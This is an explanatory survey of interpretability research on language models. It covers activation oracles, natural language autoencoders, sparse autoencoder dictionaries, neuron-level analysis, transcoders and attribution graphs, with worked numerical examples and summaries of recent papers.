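An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Activation Oracles*. They first run the model they want to study on some text and save its activations from one layer. They then give the oracle a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment, preceded by one placeholder for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h**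 at the matching placeholder:

**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers when it is treated as an arrow. If **h** has length 10 and **v** has length 50, the formula shrinks **v** to length 10 without changing its direction. Matching the lengths keeps **v** from being much larger or much smaller than the oracle's own activation. The oracle then writes an answer in ordinary words.

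The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a developer gave the model, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, they trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked an oracle for details such as favorite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Without oracle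 training, the open models were right roughly 5% of the time.

The oracles often guess wrong, and nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) adds that many answers are too vague to check. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, in which case even a correct answer reveals nothing about the model that we couldn't have learned from the text.

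Bauer and colleagues reduced these problems by training the oracle on questions about what a model was going to write next in its reasoning, worded so that the answers were hard to guess from the earlier text alone. Together with several other changes, this raised the oracle's average score from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where chance is zero. Asking repeatedly also helps. In the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only a fifth of the cases had such an answer.

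Some apparent failures came from how researchers scored the answers. One oracle seemed no better than chance at detecting whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, because it answered "no" to almost every question. But its probability of answering "yes" was higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one about 83% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the method "sacrifices the ability to drill down into mechanisms". The oracle is itself a language model, and its answer doesn't show how the activations led to it.

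### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of English in place of the list of coefficients:

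1. The researchers record an activation **h** from one layer of the model, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model called the verbalizer receives **h** in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, includes only the layers up to the one that produced **h**. It reads the description, without seeing **h**, and produces an estimate **ĥ**.
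4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the squared distance ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² is small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial style.

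They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

This score is 0 if the descriptions are no more useful than a constant guess and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line then ended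 in "mouse" or "house".

The descriptions have also helped find faults in training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before any appeared in the answer, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the team to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found some.

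But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable than claims about names or quotations. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

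Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by rewarding accurate statements only briefly at the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, which is another way to reduce errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the objective so that a description has to indicate the range of activations it could fit, not only the single best guess. This slowed the growth of false claims in the models they trained.

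The descriptions can also reveal information missing from the model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the activations evidently held information that the model did not use when answering from the text. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a translator has less room to improve on newer models' answers in this test.

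As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or a plausible method for solving a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces details that contribute little to the reconstruction with details that contribute more. Copying the text is one way to reconstruct well. When they trained one version on activations from twelve consecutive positions, its descriptions quoted much longer stretches of text than usual. That version scored about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens and no description scored 0.64.

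### Whether a fluent translation is an explanation

Anthropic announced the method to the public in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does.

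Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an activation partway through represents Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model got to Texas. If a reconstructor recovers only Texas from each description, both would get the same score. A false statement about the activation's purpose could also score well, as long as the reconstructor could recover the right activation from its words.

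The couplet seems to be a counterexample, because editing the description changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence came from altering the model's activation and observing the result, which is a separate test from reconstruction. They are right about the score, but their criticism applies less to careful use of the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, and they checked the ones in their case studies by other means. They also say the method currently can't reveal the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that each claim in a description must be true of the activation, but this also leaves out what the model then computes from the activation.

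One experiment suggests that the descriptions capture something like compositional meaning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic with the activations for single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". They tried about 30,000 combinations on four models and had the verbalizer describe the results. The expected word appeared in 80 to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. The success rate was still 77 to 82% when the third word alone never produced the expected one, so association alone does not explain this.

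The verbalizer can therefore describe combinations that were absent from its training data. But addition ignores order, so this kind of composition gives the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Such composition shows that related words differ in consistent ways, which is closer to a well-organized lexicon than to a grammar.

A good explanation should also help people predict what a model will do when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using odd behavior they found in ordinary conversations. In one example, the model Gemma explained a random-number function whose inputs were named max and min, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, much as bad names misled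 the programmers in Avidan and Feitelson's study.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Besides the conversation, Opus could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but about as often they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

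The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior in question, but it almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. The output was in fluent English and contained the right words, but the predictor still had to guess how they were related.

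Better training may help the verbalizer describe such relationships, but only if the activations contain information about them. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. After early training, neither more training nor any of their improvements raised the score, and they suggest activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In the AND and OR networks, for example, A, B and C are all active when a doctor asks about a dose. A perfect translation of those activations would be the same for both networks, so it would not reveal what happens when a teenager asks.

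## Whether the dictionary lists the right units

The comparisons with software, neuroscience and language all start from units that are already known, such as a program's variables or the words of Kalamang. Language models are a harder case because researchers choose the number of features before they train a sparse autoencoder, and that number affects which features they get.

### Fat giraffes

In an invented model, one layer has a direction for each of ten animals, ten builds and ten colors, all at right angles to one another. When the text mentions a fat yellow giraffe, the activation is the sum of three of these directions, each at strength 1. A dictionary with 30 entries, one per direction, describes this activation with three coefficients of 1. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the coefficients times the constant α, so here it is 3α.

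With room for 1,000 entries, training can lower the penalty by giving every combination its own entry. The activation has length √3, about 1.73, so a "fat yellow giraffe" entry pointing in the same direction reconstructs it exactly with a single coefficient of 1.73, and the penalty is 42% lower. A larger dictionary therefore tends to split "giraffe" into fat giraffes, thin giraffes and so on, which researchers call feature splitting.

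Some splits are informative. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found three such features in a larger dictionary. One of the three responded to strings that encode ordinary text, which are hard to tell from other base64 strings by eye.

The giraffe split, however, hides how the model works. Suppose the next layer uses the "giraffe" direction to predict the word "neck" and the "fat" direction to predict "heavy", with no weights specific to fat giraffes. The model has one rule about giraffes and necks, but someone using the long dictionary would find 100 entries that each promote "neck". Switching entries off wouldn't reveal the mistake, because removing the "fat yellow giraffe" entry makes both "neck" and "heavy" less likely. The entry therefore passes the usual test of causal relevance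 even though the model has no such variable.

The entries also depend on which combinations the text contains. Suppose it mentions fat giraffes, thin giraffes and thin flamingos, but never a fat flamingo. Three entries cover this text perfectly. If a fat flamingo then appears, the encoder matches it equally well to "fat giraffe" and "thin flamingo" and activates both at half their usual strength. The rebuilt activation contains as much giraffe as flamingo, and as much thin as fat. The model can still represent a fat flamingo correctly by adding its "fat" and "flamingo" directions.

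In a different model, a neuron in the next layer might respond only to fat giraffes, and then the dictionary entry for them would correspond to something the model uses. Both models could have identical activations in one layer, so a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer would produce the same dictionary for both. Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai raised this problem in a 2025 essay, *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*. They distinguished features of the activations, which help describe patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

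Splitting can also make the remaining entries less reliable. If a dictionary has both "giraffe" and "fat giraffe", the penalty favors leaving "giraffe" inactive whenever "fat giraffe" is active. A researcher who uses the "giraffe" entry to find passages about giraffes will then miss passages about fat giraffes. Researchers call this absorption. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both absorption and splitting among the faults of learned dictionaries.

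Another way to check a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features for a network whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned no concepts, so the features must come from the text or the method.

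This makes a sensible label weak evidence that the model computes with the feature, though dictionaries of trained models may still contain features that the model does use. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For the giraffes, the alternatives would be a model with one variable for "fat giraffe" and a model with separate variables for "fat" and "giraffe". Examples of fat flamingos would help to tell these models apart.

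### Several dictionaries for one model

If dictionaries recorded units that the model already had, dictionaries of different sizes should mostly agree, with the larger ones just adding entries. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others served the same function as existing features and could replace them.

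Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many features had parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Making the dictionary longer adds missing concepts, but it also adds combinations of concepts, so no length is clearly the right one. They suggest either looking for the units in some other way or choosing whatever size suits the task.

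Dictionaries of the same size differ too. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual features vary between training runs, while the subspaces they span recur. Two features span a plane, which contains every direction made by mixing them. One run might produce the features "large" and "heavy", and another "large and heavy" and "large but light". The two runs share no features, but both pairs span the same plane.

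Agreement about planes is progress, and it may be enough to detect whether a model represents an object's size at all. The analogies require more, because a variable name or a word refers to one particular thing. If a programmer ran a decompiler twice and got different variables for the same stretch of memory, they would not think it had found the variables.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

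A dictionary also loses some of the information in the activations. To measure how much, researchers replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and test how well the model predicts text. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

That is a large loss for a list of 16 million concepts, and it is hard to know what the missing part contained. In the fat flamingo example, half of the activation's squared length is lost, even though the encoder outputs two sensible entries. When researchers build circuits from features, they often keep the remainder as an extra component called the error term. This makes the circuit's output accurate again, but nobody can say what the error term represents.

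Arora and colleagues had this problem in mind when they returned to using neurons as the units of analysis. Finding a model's neurons doesn't require a second network, and using them leaves no error term.

### As few neurons as features

The usual argument for dictionaries was that a behavior involves far fewer features than neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the logits, or raw scores, that the model gives the two verbs.

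The researchers ranked the components by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. If the full model's score is 4, the score with every component at its average is 0, and the selected components alone give 3.8, their faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the selected components to their averages. If the score falls to 0.2, the other components produce little of the behavior on their own. They ranked the components on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and evaluated the selection on 40 new pairs.

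About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had usually looked at a layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together, and this required about 100 times as many components as using the neurons themselves. They had also used a less accurate way to estimate influence. The new comparison gave the dictionaries an advantage, because a circuit made of features could include the error term.

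Even if a behavior depends on only a few neurons, those neurons may be hard to interpret. Two hundred neurons could control a verb while each also did a dozen unrelated things in other contexts, and a test on four sentence patterns would not reveal this.

### The case against superposition

Cammarata discusses readability in the October essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis. The essay begins with InceptionV1, the image network that provided the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review.

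The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature spread into several dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had thought the network was storing "car" in that combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has since found that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly readable too. The smaller versions are the most useful part of the argument, because the two explanations predict different things for them. If a network packs unrelated concepts together when it runs out of neurons, smaller versions should have stranger neurons.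 Cammarata instead found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds.

According to Cammarata, most neurons in language models that seem to have several meanings result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

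A network with readable neurons could still have superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron with several meanings from a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Two features can use two neurons, each at 45 degrees to both, and then both neurons have mixed meanings even though the network has enough dimensions for both features. Features can also overlap when each neuron has one clear job. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) add their output to the same running list of 4,096 numbers, so their contributions must overlap there. Cammarata's evidence is encouraging, but only on whether researchers must untangle the neurons before reading them.

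### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The activations of the simple neurons described earlier never go below zero, but neurons in most recent models multiply two numbers together, so their activations can be negative too. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, and if they are 3 and −2, it is −6, which pushes later layers the opposite way.

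Counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons, because a neuron that responds to legal terms when positive and to recipes when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If the poles varied independently, 90% of poles having one main job would correspond to about 81% of neurons having one main job at each end. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the 2 to 4% of poles left unexplained is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

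The number depends even more on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Suppose its activation is about 9 on 60 passages about the *Titanic*, about 3 on 300 passages about other voyages, and about 1.5 on 40 passages about steam engines.

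| What the researcher counts | Share that is about the *Titanic* |
|---|---|
| Passages with activations above 5 | 100% |
| All passages, weighted by activation | 36% |
| All passages equally | 15% |

All three figures describe the same neuron. Treating all voyages as one topic would raise the last figure to 90%. Cammarata says the percentage depends on such choices and considers it a rough guide. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles had no arbitrary mixture at their strong activations.

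The choice of tool also matters. An automated tool described the *Titanic* neuron as having "unrelated jobs" because it used only the preceding text. In many of the passages the tool examined, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

Much lower figures from 2023 are therefore hard to compare with the new ones. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. Cammarata, who started that project, says that the tools and models have improved since. But the standard has also changed. The explanation "*Titanic*" correctly names what the neuron responds to most strongly, but it would score poorly if it had to account for the variation across all 400 passages.

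### Dropping the weak activations

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model's predictions don't depend much on them. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. If the loss starts at 2, for instance, the typical probability the model gives the right token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%.

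They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier components caused them and how later ones used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This criterion is better than whether the passages seem to be about the same thing, because it concerns what the neuron does in the model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

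AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, since even a vague label such as "American places" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most random passages. A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore contain much information about strong activations, but less is known about weak ones.

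These measurements came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In every family of models that aren't mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons per token, though these were a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
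|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the largest model is the cleanest by that measure. But someone following the model's computation on a single token has twenty times as many neurons to consider, and that increase is more relevant to the remaining work.

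The figure for the original model also depends on how the neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly legal text, a neuron in that expert can respond to little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. It is still unclear whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its router depends less on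 which token it is handling.

### One neuron that adds "John"

The evidence so far has mostly been about what makes neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute. Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running sum. Researchers can translate that list into the words it makes more likely.

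One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both when the model has to name a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible if we look only at its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John, so it would have been little help in finding that effect.

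In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

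*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons also have practical uses. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model through further training. These results count in favor of neurons as units, because neurons can be used without training a dictionary first.

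### Hunches, percentages and unusual prompts

Several interpretability researchers think Cammarata promises too much in the essay. According to Newsroom America, Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

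"Hunch" was a fair description of the language-model results in October, when they were preliminary audits. It is less fair after November, since Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published measurements that agree with the audits. The other part of Potts's objection is harder to answer. If the difficult problem is how neurons work together, finding that each has a clear job leaves most of it unsolved. Cammarata accepts that the result is not a full solution and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

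Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles with a job that somebody can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of a model's inner workings people understand. Similarly, a person could know most of the words in a legal contract and still not know what it obliges anyone to do.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations nobody has yet seen. A 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text. Weak activations that hardly matter there could still matter for a rare prompt, and the average would barely change. The dictionary had the same weakness with the fat flamingo, although here the neurons stay the same and only the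 evidence about them is incomplete.

### If neurons are the right units

The evidence for neurons as units is now good enough that a sparse autoencoder should no longer be the default choice. But it doesn't show that every important concept has its own neuron, and some concepts probably exist only as combinations of neurons. If most neurons were readable, would the three analogies still hold?

The decompiling analogy would gain the most, because the names would belong to the original program and two people examining the same model would start with the same list. But the program would still be very long. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in which one could directly affect the other in a later layer, even without counting the attention blocks. A narrow question may involve only a few of these pairs, as the 200 neurons for verb agreement suggest, but understanding everything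 the model does with a single token involves far more.

The comparison with neuroscience would be closer, and its pessimistic lesson would be harder to dismiss. Researchers would have a catalogue of what real units respond to, like the one neuroscientists have for visual cortex but nearly complete. They would also know what each neuron adds to the model's running sum, which a tuning curve does not show for a cell. The "John" neuron shows how much that can help. But the microprocessor's transistors were also real units with known inputs and outputs, and listing what they responded to did not explain the chip.

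In the comparison with language, the words would finally exist before anyone compiled the dictionary. Neurons with offshoots also resemble ordinary words, which often acquire related senses, as "mouse" did when it came to mean a device as well as an animal. Readers use the rest of a sentence to decide which sense applies, and a network must likewise use other activations to distinguish "do it yourself" from the letters "iy". The list of senses leaves out how the network does this, which is part of the grammar.

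Labels for readable neurons would therefore still be only a dictionary. In the example about drug doses, A, B and C could each be a neuron with one job and a perfect label, and nobody could tell from the labels whether C requires both A and B or only one of them. Similarly, the label on the neuron that adds "John" is right for both the password tool and the Gospel, but a researcher would have to trace the earlier layers to find out how the model arrived at John in either case.

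## From named features to working mechanisms

Researchers can trace how a model arrived at an answer, and they have done enough of this since 2024 to give a rough idea of how much work is left. Counting the possible connections between features is a natural way to start estimating that work, although it gives an overestimate.

### Counting the connections

The largest dictionary that Anthropic published in 2024, for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million features. If a later layer had a dictionary of the same size, there would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ pairs of features in which the earlier one could affect the later one. Checking one pair per second would take about 37 million years.

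Most of these pairs don't matter, because very few features are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 30 million features spread across the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. On average, only 235 were active on a token, which leaves fewer than 28,000 pairs. Ten tokens can still have over a million pairs, because a feature at one position can affect features at later positions.

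Researchers can't easily use the weights to find the important pairs once for all texts, because all the features add to the same running sum of activations and take input from it. Nearly every pair therefore has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model more likely to name a game, many had no clear relation to games.

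They got better results by adjusting each weight for how often the two features are active together. If the earlier feature's activation is a₁ and the later one's is a₂, then

adjusted weight = weight × (average of a₁a₂) / (average of a₂)

Suppose the weight is 2 and the earlier feature's activations on four tokens are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the later feature's activations are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the two features are never active on the same token, and the adjusted weight is 0. If they are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the features are both active on one token, and the adjusted weight is 1. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

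The adjustment also hides some connections that matter. When one feature suppresses another, the two are seldom active together because of that suppression. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and that features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. The averages also depend on the text researchers choose, so a connection that matters only for a rare prompt would almost disappear.

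### From one side of a layer to the other

Even a single pair of features can be hard to study. A typical layer of a language model has an attention block followed by an MLP, which is a block of neurons. A sparse autoencoder feature that is active before the MLP usually changes the input of many neurons, and a feature after the MLP combines the outputs of many neurons.

Each neuron's response also depends on the rest of its input. Suppose a feature adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input. If the rest of the input is 2, the neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3, but if the rest is −4, the neuron outputs zero with or without the feature. The link between two features combines the responses of thousands of such neurons, so it can change from one text to the next.

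*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one text. This one case doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution is the transcoder, a second network that does the MLP's job using features. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into the MLP and has to produce what comes out:

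**z** = ReLU(W₁**x** + **b**₁)

T(**x**) = W₂**z** + **b**₂

Here **x** is the MLP's input and **z** lists the features' activations. The loss is like a sparse autoencoder's, but with the MLP's output as the target and λ as the weight of the sparsity penalty:

L = ‖MLP(**x**) − T(**x**)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

Each feature now has two directions. Its encoder direction **e** determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction **d** is what it adds to the running sum. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is then

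z(earlier) × (**d**(earlier) · **e**(later))

Only the first factor, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the text. If the earlier feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the later feature's encoder direction is (1, 0.5), their dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. An activation of 3 therefore always contributes 3 to the later feature's input.

The same calculation works for tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest contributions included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from the weights alone that the feature detects mainly Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on a somewhat larger model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, so transcoders gave them readable connections without making the features less readable.

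In the decompiling analogy, a transcoder supplies statements as well as names. As Bushnaq and colleagues objected, those statements still belong to an approximate rewrite of the program.

### How an attribution graph explains one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features, tokens and other components contributed to one output. Ameisen and colleagues make one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. This shortens the chains of features that somebody has to follow.
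2. They run the prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes back in as "error nodes".
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values. These patterns set how much each position draws on earlier ones. The output now matches the original model's exactly for this prompt, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions.
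4. A program removes the parts that contribute least to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behavior explained by 20%.
5. Researchers group similar features by hand, then suppress or strengthen the groups in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is necessary because the transcoder may get the right answer in a different way from the model.

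### Adding 36 and 59

One of the most complete examples is how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

| Step | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the two numbers | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | Near 36, near 60 |
| Features of the combination | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 |
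| Features of the sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The two paths then meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The middle row may look unnecessary, but a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input is something that depends on the first number, plus something that depends on the second, plus a constant:

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + k

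Therefore, h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4), because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side would have to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations, much like entries in an addition table.

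To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and kept the approximate size. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The two paths were largely separate, since disrupting one left the other mostly intact.

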